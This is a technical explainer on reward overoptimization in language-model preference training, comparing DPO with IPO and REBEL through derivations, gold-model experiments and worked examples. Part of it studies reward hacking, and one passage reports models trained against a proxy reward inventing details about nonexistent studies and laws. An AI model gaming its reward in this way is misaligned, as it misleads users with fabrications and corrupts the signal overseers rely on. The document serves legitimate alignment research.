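# Overoptimization under squared-loss and logistic preference objectives: the evidence on IPO, REBEL and DPO

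## Preference training and how overoptimization is measured

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. Developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one labeled, and train the model to be more likely to write answers like the better ones. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a widely used method from 2023, uses a logistic loss, which keeps falling as the model separates the two answers further. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) and REBEL, a regression-based method, use a squared loss, which is lowest at a finite separation. The argument for the squared loss is that a finite target should curb overoptimization, in which further training improves the measure being optimized while the answers stop improving or get worse. Most direct tests of that argument date from 2024 and used models of 1 to 11 billion parameters, which is small by the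 standards of late 2026.

### From labelled pairs to an objective

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer takes a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text, and trains it further on examples of good answers. The resulting model usually serves as the reference model, which is the starting point of preference training. The developer does not want the trained model to stray far from it. To make each training pair, a labeller compares two answers to the same prompt and picks one, called the chosen answer; the other is the rejected answer. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gathered about 65,000 such comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. The labels were noisy even under close supervision. Hired labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

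The usual way to turn such labels into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assigns every answer a reward r and assumes that only the difference in reward matters:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Developers fit a reward model, typically a language model altered to output a single number, by finding the rewards that make the observed labels most probable. The labels do not determine the absolute level of the rewards, because adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt does not change the differences.

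In the classic recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer then trains the language model to maximize

expected reward − β × KL distance

The KL distance (Kullback-Leibler divergence) is the average, over the trained model's own answers, of log(trained probability / reference probability). It is zero when the two models match, and it grows as the trained model shifts weight to answers that the reference model rarely gives. The regularization coefficient β sets how strongly training holds the model to the reference. Stiennon and colleagues included the KL term to discourage the model from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and to keep its answers close to those on which the reward model was trained.

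This objective has an exact solution. Leaving the prompt out of the notation, and writing π for the probability that a model gives to an answer y, the best possible model is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference model gives two answers equal probability and their rewards differ by 1. With β = 1, the optimal model favours the better answer by about 2.7 to 1. With β = 0.1, it does so by about 22,000 to 1. Nobody can compute Z for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible text. Practitioners therefore approach the solution by reinforcement learning, most often with an algorithm called PPO: the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the model. This is online training, since the answers come from the model during training.

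### The log-ratio gap and the family of losses

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, saw that Z drops out as soon as one compares two answers to the same prompt. Their derivation solves the equation above for the reward, takes the difference between the chosen and the rejected answer, and puts the result into the Bradley-Terry model:

r(y) = β log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + β log Z

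r(chosen) − r(rejected) = β × { log[π*(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − log[π*(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)] }

DPO loss = −log σ(β × log-ratio gap)

The log-ratio gap is the expression in braces, with π* replaced by the model being trained. It starts at zero because that model begins as a copy of the reference. If training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one, the gap becomes 2 log 2, or about 1.39. For a single answer, β times the log of the trained-to-reference ratio is the implicit reward. DPO thus needs no reward model, and it trains offline, on a fixed set of answers rather than fresh samples, so it takes little compute. But the equivalence with RLHF holds between exact optima, and it implies little about a model partway through training on a limited set of pairs.

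The derivation also allows functions other than the logistic. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) wrote the whole family of losses as the average of f(β × log-ratio gap) over the training pairs. The function f is convex and slopes downward at zero, so the first steps of training widen the gap in favour of the chosen answer.

| Method | f(z), where z = β × log-ratio gap | Slope of f at wide gaps |
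|---|---|---|
| DPO (logistic) | log(1 + e^(−z)) | negative, shrinking towards zero |
| IPO (squared) | (z − 1)² | positive beyond z = 1 |
| SLiC (hinge) | max(0, 1 − z) | zero beyond z = 1 |

The dispute over the losses is about the differences shown in the last column. Under the logistic loss, training keeps widening the gap, but more and more slowly. The hinge loss, used by a method called SLiC, stops widening the gap once z reaches 1. The squared loss shrinks the gap if it exceeds a target. IPO's target is 1/β in this notation, while REBEL takes its target from a difference in measured rewards.

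The same β also gives different regularization strengths under different losses. Tang and colleagues expanded f around zero, where training begins, and found that every smooth member of the family behaves there like the squared loss with a coefficient of |f″(0)/f′(0)| × β. For the logistic function the ratio is one half, so a DPO run at β = 0.1 starts out like an IPO run at β = 0.05, and at equal β DPO is regularized less than IPO.

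### Gold models and the overoptimization curve

Goodhart's law states that a measure stops being useful once people make it a target. Stiennon and colleagues observed this effect in 2020. As they optimized summaries harder against their reward model, human judges rated the summaries better at first and then worse. Measuring this rise and fall precisely takes more human labels than most groups can afford.

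Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, did without the humans. They took a reward model of 6 billion parameters and let its scores stand for the truth. This gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher score as preferred. On these labels, less a tenth held back for testing, they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimized a language model against a proxy, in most runs with no KL penalty at all. The proxy score climbed. The gold score rose, peaked and fell as the KL distance grew. For reinforcement learning they fitted the gold score with

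R(d) = d(α − β log d), where d is the square root of the KL distance

and R is the gain over the starting model. Both α and β are constants fitted to the data. This β is unrelated to the regularization coefficient, an unlucky clash of notation that runs through the literature. A little calculus gives the shape of the curve: the peak lies at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain is back to zero at e times that value, which is about 7.4 times the KL distance of the peak. A model can thus travel well past its best point before it is worse than when it started. The formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, and Gao and colleagues note that it probably fails there. Larger proxies had a smaller fitted β, which moves the peak outwards.

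Gao and colleagues also found that adding a KL penalty did not raise the gold score attainable at a given KL distance. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, although they cautioned that this could depend on their settings. They also compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL distance for a similar amount of optimization, so they concluded that KL distance should not be used to compare the amount of optimization across methods. This problem is probably smaller, though not absent, in plots comparing DPO with IPO, because both losses train the same kind of model on the same pairs.

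Overoptimization can occur without a fall in the gold score. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, using language models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, a pair of gold models and a light KL penalty (β = 0.005). Over 600 steps the proxy reward rose steadily, while the gold reward levelled off and lost at most 0.10 standard deviations from its peak. Between 41% and 66% of the proxy gain was not matched by a gain in gold reward. Models trained against one of the proxies invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in 97% to 100% of test questions, up from 83% and 95% before training. A good deal of exploitation can therefore occur while the gold curve stays flat, so a definition of overoptimization has to cover stalled as well as falling quality.

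### Measuring without a reward model

DPO and IPO train no separate reward model, so there is no proxy score to track. Rafailov and colleagues ended their 2023 paper by asking how overoptimization would appear in DPO. A year later, an overlapping team addressed the question in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024). They called reward hacking "not well-defined" for such methods. They kept KL distance as the horizontal axis but replaced the gold score with a judge win rate, the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summary to the one in the dataset. Under this measure, overoptimization is a win rate that rises and later falls as the KL distance grows. They also fitted the 2022 curve to this pattern.

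One could instead treat the implicit reward as the proxy, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) does when it extends its theory of reward hacking to DPO. Training pushes this quantity up, but it matters a great deal which answers one measures it on. In the 2024 experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, neither the implicit reward's accuracy in ranking answer pairs nor the training loss had a discernible relation to the win rate among models of the same size. Lamparth and colleagues proved a related result about attempts to remove a bias, such as a preference for longer answers, from a reward. No score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish removing the bias from moving it elsewhere, even if the true reward of every answer is known, so the evaluator has to look at what the trained model writes.

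Judge win rates do measure this, but their weak point is the judge. When Rafailov and colleagues compared GPT-4 with people in 2023, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 54% of the time when the prompt also asked which summary was more concise, and 47% when it did not. With the simpler prompt, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, enough to reverse the ranking of the two methods. On individual DPO comparisons, GPT-4 agreed with people 67% to 70% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other (65%).

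Judges have since become less biased by answer length. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models, including frontier systems of early 2026, under a single rubric and found a correlation between answer length and verdict of less than 0.011 in every one. They did not test the original GPT-4, so the result does not rule out length bias in the experiments of 2023 and 2024. Some judges still favoured answers in a particular position. Raw agreement also overstates how well judges match human labels. A judge with 85% raw agreement on MT-Bench, a set of chat comparisons, scores only about 0.48 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises a more basic doubt. Where people have no settled view for a label to record, a judge's agreement with the label is not evidence that the judge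 is right.

A gold model's preferences are treated as the true ones by definition, and it can grade every checkpoint with little effort. Tang and colleagues used an 11-billion-parameter gold preference model, which compares two answers directly instead of scoring each. Using a gold model makes the experiment less realistic. Gao and colleagues point out that their set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people actually want. Wang and colleagues checked their gold models against judges from other model families, and the judges agreed with the gold models on 85% to 87% of pairs.

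Overoptimization can disappear when preference labels are too consistent. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a simulator for preference training, compared human labels with two kinds of simulated labels. Win rate rose and then fell with human labels, and also with labels from a pool of 13 simulated annotators, a quarter of which were flipped at random. It did not fall with labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, even though that prompt agreed with people more often than the pool did. Results from that prompt alone would have suggested that training could safely continue much longer. Noise cannot be the whole explanation, since Gao and colleagues used perfectly consistent labels and still saw the gold score turn down.

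### Overoptimization and overfitting to pairs

A model overfits when it matches the labels on its training pairs more closely than the underlying preferences justify, giving mistaken labels as much weight as considered ones. The standard check is whether the loss on held-out pairs rises while the training loss falls. Gao and colleagues treat overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law in which the proxy is the score on a finite sample.

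Overoptimization can occur without overfitting to the training pairs. Suppose the longer answer is usually the better one in both the training and held-out pairs. A model that learns to favour length will predict the held-out labels well, but it may pad its own answers beyond the point where more text helps. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found that direct methods often deteriorate during the first pass through the data, before the model has seen any pair twice. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) warn against using validation loss to decide when to stop DPO, because it is only a loose proxy for the quality of the model's answers. Evidence that a squared loss reduces overfitting to the pairs therefore does not establish that it reduces overoptimization.

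## The argument that a finite target gap prevents overoptimization

Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that DPO's optimum can ignore the KL penalty. If one answer always wins its comparison with another, the optimal model never gives the losing answer, however large β is. They proposed IPO, which uses a squared loss, as the remedy. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) teaches that DPO has no natural stopping point and that IPO generalizes better because it does not memorize its training data. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual of a popular training library, presents IPO as an answer to overfitting. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, claims only that a finite margin changes what happens when a model can separate the chosen answers from the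 rejected ones almost perfectly. That narrower claim can be proved with algebra, but the claim about generalization needs experiments.

### Why unanimous labels overwhelm the KL penalty

Azar and colleagues start from a general objective, which the model should maximize:

average of Ψ(P(y preferred to y′)) − τ × KL distance

The model being trained generates y, while y′ comes from the source of the training answers. Ψ can be any non-decreasing function, and τ corresponds to β. RLHF and DPO correspond to one choice of Ψ, the log-odds log[p/(1 − p)], because under the Bradley-Terry model the log-odds of a preference equal the difference in reward.

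A given increase in a preference probability adds more to the log-odds when the probability is near 100%. Raising it from 50% to 60% adds 0.41, while raising it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3, even though the second change affects the outcome of fewer than one comparison in a hundred. At 100% the log-odds are infinite, so no finite multiple of the KL distance can offset them.

Labels in preference datasets are very often unanimous, because the datasets often have just one label for each pair. Suppose that people prefer answer A to answer B 80% of the time. A single label is always unanimous, and even three labels will all favour A about half the time.

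Classic RLHF has some protection against this. Azar and colleagues argue that a separately trained reward model underfits such labels and never reaches the infinite rewards they imply, which keeps the final model closer to the reference. DPO skips the reward model and loses that protection, though they accept that early stopping can still limit the damage. Logistic regression behaves the same way. Tang and colleagues note in *Generalized Preference Optimization* that a logistic classifier on perfectly separable data finds a sensible boundary and then keeps scaling its predictions towards infinity.

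### From the IPO objective to a squared loss

The remedy is a bounded Ψ, and the simplest is the identity, which leaves the probability as it is. Let s(y) be the probability that a labeller prefers y to a random answer from the source of the training answers. The objective becomes

average of s(y) over the model's own answers − τ × KL distance

This is the RLHF objective with s(y) as the reward, so its solution has the same exponential form, and dividing the solution for one answer by that for another gives the gap:

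π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(s(y)/τ) / Z

gap between y and y′ = [s(y) − s(y′)] / τ

Since s(y) lies between 0 and 1, no gap at this optimum can exceed 1/τ.

One could train a model by penalizing the squared difference between the two sides of the second equation, except that nobody knows s(y). The dataset contains only labels. Let I equal 1 if the labeller preferred y to y′ and 0 otherwise. Azar and colleagues proved that minimizing the average of

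(gap − I/τ)²

leads to the same model. The substitution does not hold pair by pair: I averages one half over all pairs, while s(y) − s(y′) averages zero. It holds in the aggregate. When one expands the squares, the model and the target meet only in the product of the gap and the target, and that product has the same average in both versions. This step requires the two answers in a pair to be independent draws from one source.

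Each labelled pair then supplies two terms. With the chosen answer first, I is 1. With the rejected answer first, I is 0 and the gap changes sign, which squaring removes. Their average is

½ × [(gap − 1/τ)² + gap²] = (gap − 1/(2τ))² + constant

The squared term on the right is the IPO loss. Training regresses the log-ratio gap of every pair toward the same number, 1/(2τ). Azar and colleagues also multiply the loss by τ, which does not change which policy minimizes it.

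Tang and colleagues give a shorter derivation of IPO. If rewards are fitted to the labels by least squares instead of logistic regression, the best-fitting reward is s(y) plus a constant, and replacing rewards with log-ratios, as DPO does, then yields IPO. DPO therefore treats the reward of an answer as a score on the log-odds scale, which has no upper limit, whereas IPO treats it as a probability.

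Some recent training data do not meet the independence requirement. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, took their chosen answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model and their rejected answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter one. IPO training on such pairs would still push each gap toward 1/(2τ), but the resulting model would not in general optimize the objective that motivates the loss.

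### REBEL's target

Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, reached a squared loss from reinforcement learning. Training proceeds in rounds. Each round starts from the current model π_t and pursues the objective

average reward − (1/η) × KL distance from π_t

Here 1/η has the role of β, so a larger η permits a longer step. The exact solution is π_t(y) × exp(η r(y)) / Z. As in DPO, comparing two answers to the same prompt removes Z:

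log[π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)] − log[π_{t+1}(y′)/π_t(y′)] = η × [r(y) − r(y′)]

With a real language model, training cannot make this equation hold exactly for every possible pair. REBEL therefore minimizes the squared difference between the two sides. After division by η, the loss is

(gap/η − [r(y) − r(y′)])²

The target gap is the difference in reward multiplied by η or, equivalently, divided by β. In the standard version, the current model generates at least one of the two answers, and a reward model scores both.

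IPO sets the same target for every pair, whether the chosen answer is slightly or vastly better. According to *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025), a uniform target amplifies the signal from pairs of nearly equal quality and dampens the signal from clear-cut ones, compared with training on the true reward differences. REBEL's target varies with the reward difference and is zero for two equally good answers. Online versions of DPO and IPO also use a reward or preference model, but reduce its output to a win or a loss.

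REBEL also measures the gap from the latest model, which is the original reference only in the first round. If every regression were exact and the rewards stayed the same, the gap relative to the original model after T rounds would be T × η × the reward difference. Gao and colleagues chose to update the reference each round because this let them prove stronger guarantees of improvement than a fixed reference would.

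### What the target limits

IPO gives each training pair a fixed, finite target gap, but its loss has no upper limit because it grows with the square of the distance from that target.

Fitted gaps can also exceed the target. Suppose labellers prefer A to B, B to C, and A to C. The gap between A and C must equal the sum of the other two, so the three gaps cannot all equal the target of 1/(2τ). At τ = 0.1 the target is 5, and the least-squares fit gives a gap of 3.3 for each neighbouring pair and 6.7 for A and C. REBEL's targets are finite whenever the rewards are, but they have no upper limit if the reward model's scores are unbounded.

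A finite gap does not by itself limit the model's distance from the reference either. If training divides the probabilities of both answers by 1,000, their gap stays the same, and the lost probability goes to other answers. Azar and colleagues' proof that the IPO loss has a single optimum assumes that the source of the training answers covers every answer the reference model can give. In the REBEL paper, Gao and colleagues show that one round's KL distance is bounded if the rewards are bounded and the regression is exact for all answers, including those outside the training data. They call such accuracy an "extremely strong condition" and base their main guarantee on a weaker one.

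### A worked example with two answers

In a simple example, a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, and labellers always prefer A. The reference model and the source of the training pairs both give each answer a probability of one half. A random opponent for A is B half the time, and A wins. Otherwise it is A itself, which counts as an even chance. A's probability of beating a random opponent, s(A), is therefore 0.75, while s(B) is 0.25, so the IPO gap is 0.5/τ. Azar and colleagues calculate that the trained model gives A with probability σ(0.5/τ), which is 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.993 at τ = 0.1. At τ = 0.01 the gap is 50. DPO has no finite optimum here at any β.

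If labellers prefer A only 80% of the time and both coefficients are 0.1, DPO reaches its optimum where σ(β × gap) = 0.8, so the gap is log 4 / 0.1, or 13.9. For IPO, the target gap is 5 for 80% of the labels and −5 for the other 20%, and the squared loss is lowest at their average, 3. The DPO model favours A by about a million to one and the IPO model by about 20 to one. The next table gives the results for other rates of agreement.

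| Share of labels favouring A | Optimal gap, DPO (β = 0.1) | Optimal gap, IPO (τ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 4.9 |
| 100% | none (infinite) | 5.0 |

At equal coefficients, the two losses regularize unequally at the optimum as well as at the start of training. In the 80% case, DPO would need β = 0.46 to match IPO's gap of 3, and IPO would need τ = 0.022 to match DPO's gap of 13.9. No single conversion factor works at every level of agreement, because at equal coefficients DPO's gap is about four times IPO's when labellers are nearly evenly split and more than nine times IPO's when 99% of them agree. The comparison is harder with many answers, because *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives an explicit formula for IPO's optimum, but DPO's is generally defined only implicitly, as the solution of an equation.

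IPO's bound also loosens as the coefficient τ shrinks. A gap of 50 is finite, but it favours A by about 5 × 10²¹ to one, which nobody sampling from the model could distinguish from an infinite gap. IPO lets a developer choose how closely the model stays to the reference in this example, but a very small τ barely restrains it.

In the 80% case, if the reward model has learned the Bradley-Terry rewards exactly, A's reward exceeds B's by log 4, or 1.39. With β = 0.1 (η = 10), REBEL's target gap in the first round is then 13.9, which matches DPO's optimum and is far wider than IPO's. A squared loss therefore does not narrow the gap by itself. IPO's gap is narrower because it uses a probability as the reward, while REBEL's targets depend on the scores it receives.

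### How hard each loss pushes during training

The optimum is where training would end if it ran for long enough, but the gradient determines how strongly each pair is pushed along the way. For DPO, the strength of the push towards a wider gap is β × σ(−β × gap), as Lambert derives. For IPO, it is 2 × (1/(2τ) − gap). Because these quantities are on different scales, the table below gives each as a multiple of its value at the start of training, when the gap is zero. Both β and τ are again 0.1, so IPO's target gap is 5.

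| Current gap | DPO push | IPO push |
|---|---|---|
| −50 (strongly against the label) | 1.99 | 11 |
| 0 (start of training) | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 0.88 | 0.5 |
| 5 (IPO's target) | 0.76 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.54 | −1 |
| 50 | 0.01 | −9 |

When the gap reaches IPO's target, IPO stops pushing it wider, but DPO still pushes with three quarters of its initial strength. At a gap of 50, DPO's push has fallen to about 1% of its initial strength, while IPO pulls the gap back towards the target, more strongly the further the gap exceeds it.

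Because its push fades, DPO can take a long time to reach extreme gaps. With plain gradient descent in the two-answer example, and labels that always favour A, the gap eventually grows with the logarithm of training time, so each tenfold increase in training adds about 2.3/β, or 23 at β = 0.1. The lack of a finite optimum therefore does not show that a run of ordinary length ends with an extreme gap. A smaller β delays the fading. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that the logistic function then responds less to differences in the gap and updates remain active on more examples. At β = 0.01, DPO still has 76% of its initial push at a gap of 50.

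The first row of the table matters for mislabelled pairs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says that IPO limits the influence of a wrong label. IPO does limit the target, which becomes a gap of 5 in the wrong direction instead of an infinite one, but it doesn't limit the gradient. When the model firmly disagrees with a label, IPO's gradient grows in proportion to the disagreement, whereas DPO's never exceeds twice its starting value.

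### Conventions for the coefficient

Papers write the squared loss in two forms, whose targets differ by a factor of two at the same coefficient value. Azar and colleagues use a target of 1/(2τ). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* and *Margin Adaptive DPO* use the same target but write β for τ. *Generalized Preference Optimization* and the 2024 study by Rafailov and colleagues write the loss as (β × gap − 1)², whose target is 1/β. The two forms have the same optimum when β in the second form equals 2τ. For example, a run at β = 0.1 in the second form has a target of 10, which corresponds to τ = 0.05 in Azar and colleagues' form.

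The factor of two also affects comparisons with DPO. Under Tang and colleagues' approximation for the start of training, DPO at β = 0.1 resembles IPO at β = 0.05 with a target of 1/β. In the original IPO notation, this is τ = 0.025, a quarter of DPO's coefficient. This matches the fourfold difference between the two methods' optimal gaps when labellers are almost evenly split.

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) give the target gap as β/2 in the main text of *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* but use 1/(2β) in the appendix. They also state that a larger β means stronger regularization, which is consistent only with the appendix's target.

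The derivation above uses the log-probability of a whole answer, which is the sum over its tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). In another description of its IPO option, however, Hugging Face specifies the average over the tokens. If both answers are 100 tokens long, a target gap of 5 between the averages is a gap of 500 between the sums, so the same coefficient imposes a far looser limit.

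The phrase "target margin" can also be misleading. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) uses it for methods such as SimPO and ODPO, which subtract a fixed number from the reward difference inside the logistic loss. This shifts the logistic curve sideways, but the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, so these methods have no finite target gap in the sense used for IPO and REBEL.

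### The argument in four premises

Rafailov and colleagues summarize the case for IPO by saying that DPO's objective always rewards a wider gap, and so does not effectively enforce the KL constraint, while IPO instead uses a squared loss with a fixed margin. They add that fixed margins had already made related methods in reinforcement learning and imitation learning more stable. Concluding from this that a squared loss prevents overoptimization requires four premises.

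1. **The logistic loss drives gaps too wide.** This has to be true of real training runs, which are finite and fit many overlapping pairs with one network, and not just of the optimum for a pair with unanimous labels.
2. **The squared loss stops this in practice.** Gaps in the trained model have to stay reasonably near their targets, and the developer has to choose a coefficient that makes those targets modest.
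3. **Limiting the gaps on training pairs limits the KL distance.** The gap concerns answers in the dataset, while the KL distance is an average over answers that the trained model writes itself.
4. **At a given KL distance, or with each loss well tuned, the squared loss yields better true quality.** Here the comparison is between the answers that people or a gold model would judge, after removing the effect of unequal regularization.

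The first three premises support the claim that IPO is regularized more than DPO at the same coefficient. But a developer can also regularize DPO more, by raising β or stopping training sooner. In the 80% example, DPO at β = 0.46 produces the same model as IPO at τ = 0.1. If a language model's quality rises and then falls with KL distance along the same curve for either loss, IPO at 0.1 might beat DPO at 0.1 simply because DPO had passed the peak. Retuning DPO would then remove IPO's advantage, much as early stopping could replace the KL penalty in the experiments of Gao, Schulman and Hilton.

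A stronger claim for the squared loss therefore requires evidence that it achieves higher quality at the same KL distance or reaches a higher peak. Tang and colleagues use the first test to compare online and offline training. The second test tunes each method separately and compares the best results. These tests can disagree, because two losses may reach the same peak while one loses quality more slowly beyond it. That loss would still be useful to a developer who can do only a little tuning. Showing that it is less sensitive to tuning requires a sweep over a wide range of coefficients for both losses, since a narrow range shared by both could be near IPO's best setting and far from DPO's.

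## Overfitting to the training pairs

The first two premises are that DPO drives the log-ratio gaps on its training pairs too wide in real training, and that IPO keeps those gaps near a modest target. Azar and colleagues support both with experiments on toy problems. Language models differ from those problems in ways that could weaken the effect, and direct tests on language models give mixed results.

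### The bandit experiments

Azar and colleagues used bandit problems, in which a model chooses among a few fixed actions without a prompt. In the first two, the model consists of three numbers, one per action, which a softmax converts into probabilities. They trained it with the Adam optimizer for 18,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, drawing nine pairs at random for each step. They ran every setting with ten random seeds, and the results hardly varied.

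The first dataset, D1, contains each pair of actions once and ranks them completely, with A beating B and C, and B beating C. DPO ended up always choosing A at every value of τ (here the coefficient of both methods). IPO stayed close to the reference when τ was large and moved towards A as τ shrank. With a uniform reference, minimizing IPO's loss gives A a probability of 0.45 at τ = 1 and 0.96 at τ = 0.1.

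DPO diverges on D1 because the labels are unanimous and consistent with a single ranking. Three comparisons can instead form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, a case Azar and colleagues set aside. The three score gaps around a cycle must add up to zero, so widening one narrows another, and DPO's loss is lowest when all three are zero. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that using a larger model does not remove this constraint, because DPO represents every preference as a difference between two scores.

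The second dataset, D3, concerns an action that never wins. Azar and colleagues report that DPO pushed its probability to zero at every τ, while IPO lowered it by an amount that depended on τ. They consider this less disruptive than the first failure but much more common in real data, where many answers appear only once and so may never win. But the dataset as printed cannot produce this result. It has one win for A over B and one for B over A, and C never appears. Both losses depend only on the gap between A and B, so C would keep its initial probability of about one third. The reported behaviour would fit a dataset in which C appears and loses, such as one with A over B and B over C.

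Another example has four actions and uncertain preferences. D beats each of the others 75% of the time. A beats B 99% of the time but loses to C and D 75% of the time. Azar and colleagues report that at τ = 0.1, IPO picked D and DPO picked A. They attribute DPO's choice to the extra weight that log-odds give to A's near-certain win. The printed probabilities do not support this account. If all pairs are equally common, DPO's optimum ranks actions by their average share of wins, which is 75% for D and about 50% for A. Averaging the log-odds also puts D first. Azar and colleagues may have trained on a small sample of labels whose frequencies differed from the printed probabilities. The example is weak evidence that the two losses lead to different choices of action.

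Anyone can check the result on D1 with algebra, so it does not have this problem. It confirms both premises for a model that is free to fit each comparison and trains for a very long time. Azar and colleagues call their experiments minimal and leave tests on language models to future work.

### What changes in a language model

The most obvious difference between the bandit and language model training is repetition. In 18,000 steps of nine draws, each of D1's three pairs is drawn about 54,000 times, while a language model is usually trained on each pair one to five times. Adam also helps DPO reach extreme gaps in the bandit. It divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, so the gap keeps growing fairly quickly even after DPO's gradient has become small.

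The bandit also has a separate parameter for each action, whereas a language model uses the same weights to determine the probabilities of all answers. An update that widens the gap between one pair of answers therefore changes many other gaps, and the labels for some of those pairs may favor the opposite change. This should limit overfitting under both losses. But a large model has enough capacity to memorize many labels, and in many chat datasets each answer appears in only one pair, so the labels cannot form a cycle that would prevent the model from fitting them all. Developers can also limit overfitting by stopping training early.

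### Likelihood and quality within one pass

In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) trained two Cohere models, of 7 and 35 billion parameters, with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss. They tried six coefficients for each loss and made a single pass through the data. The datasets were UltraFeedback, with 62,600 training pairs, and a private collection of more than 100,000. The researchers used a reward model to compare the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with those of GPT-3.5-Turbo and four other models, and converted the difference in score into a win probability.

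Raising the likelihood of the chosen answers did not reliably raise the win probability. A quadratic curve fitted the relation between the two with about 25% less error than a straight line at both model sizes. The best checkpoints tended to lie in the middle of the range rather than where the chosen answers were most likely and the rejected ones least likely. In the 7-billion-parameter runs on UltraFeedback, very wide gaps between the likelihoods of chosen and rejected answers accompanied a falling win probability under both IPO and DPO, especially after 1,000 steps. One pass through the data takes about 1,950 steps at the batch size used, so the decline began before the models had seen any pair twice.

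The decline therefore still occurred at some coefficients despite IPO's finite target. This does not refute the second premise, because a small τ sets a distant target that may not restrain the model. The curves also do not show whether IPO reached its targets, because Shi and colleagues plotted average log-likelihoods per token on held-out pairs without subtracting the reference model's. IPO's target applies instead to the log-ratio of whole answers.

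They also found two warning signs in the model's ten most probable next tokens. With DPO and IPO, the entropy of these ten (how evenly probability is spread among them) rose at first, as the chosen answers lost probability and plausible alternatives gained it. Later the entropy fell, and it often turned at the same point in training as the win probability. They interpret this to mean that the tokens of the chosen answers had by then become less likely than irrelevant ones. With the hinge loss, entropy kept rising, but the combined probability of the ten tokens shrank. The model then drew more often on unlikely tokens, which can make it switch languages mid-answer. A developer could stop training when either sign appears.

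The best likelihood for the chosen answers also depends on the task. On two sets of factual questions, models that gave the chosen answers a higher likelihood recalled facts better. Models with a somewhat lower likelihood gave more varied answers and did better on open-ended prompts, up to a point.

### Reversed labels and repeated passes

Researchers can test overfitting to the training pairs more directly by reversing a known share of the labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the error rate of most real annotation at 5% to 20%, while *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates of 20% to 40%.

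The harm from randomly reversed labels comes when a model learns them individually, since the reversals don't widen the gaps by themselves. Reversing a share ε of the labels multiplies every gap at IPO's optimum by 1 − 2ε. At 40%, the gaps shrink to a fifth, as they would if τ were five times larger, and the ranking of the answers stays the same. For DPO, reversals make an infinite optimum finite, because the labels are no longer unanimous. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) reports DPO experiments consistent with this, in which KL distance grew more slowly over one pass when 10% or 30% of the labels were wrong.

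DPO seems to learn reversed preference labels over repeated passes. Liang and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter versions of Mistral and Llama 2 to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with the chosen ones. With 20% of labels reversed, Mistral's win rate fell from 56.8% after one pass to 48.6% after three, and Llama 2's fell from 42.4% to 39.2%. With the original labels, Llama 2's win rate rose from 49.0% to 53.6% between the first and second passes. As training went on, DPO's losses on reversed and correct pairs also became harder to tell apart, as one would expect if the model were fitting the wrong labels.

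They did not track IPO across training passes, but they compared it with DPO at three noise levels. The table gives win rates in percent, with DPO first and IPO second.

| Model and dataset | Original labels | 20% reversed | 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 90.6 / 88.5 | 86.2 / 87.3 | 82.7 / 82.9 |
| Mistral, Alpaca | 69.8 / 68.7 | 68.3 / 64.6 | 65.8 / 61.7 |
| Mistral, Reddit summaries | 63.0 / 62.0 | 56.8 / 57.0 | 49.6 / 45.2 |
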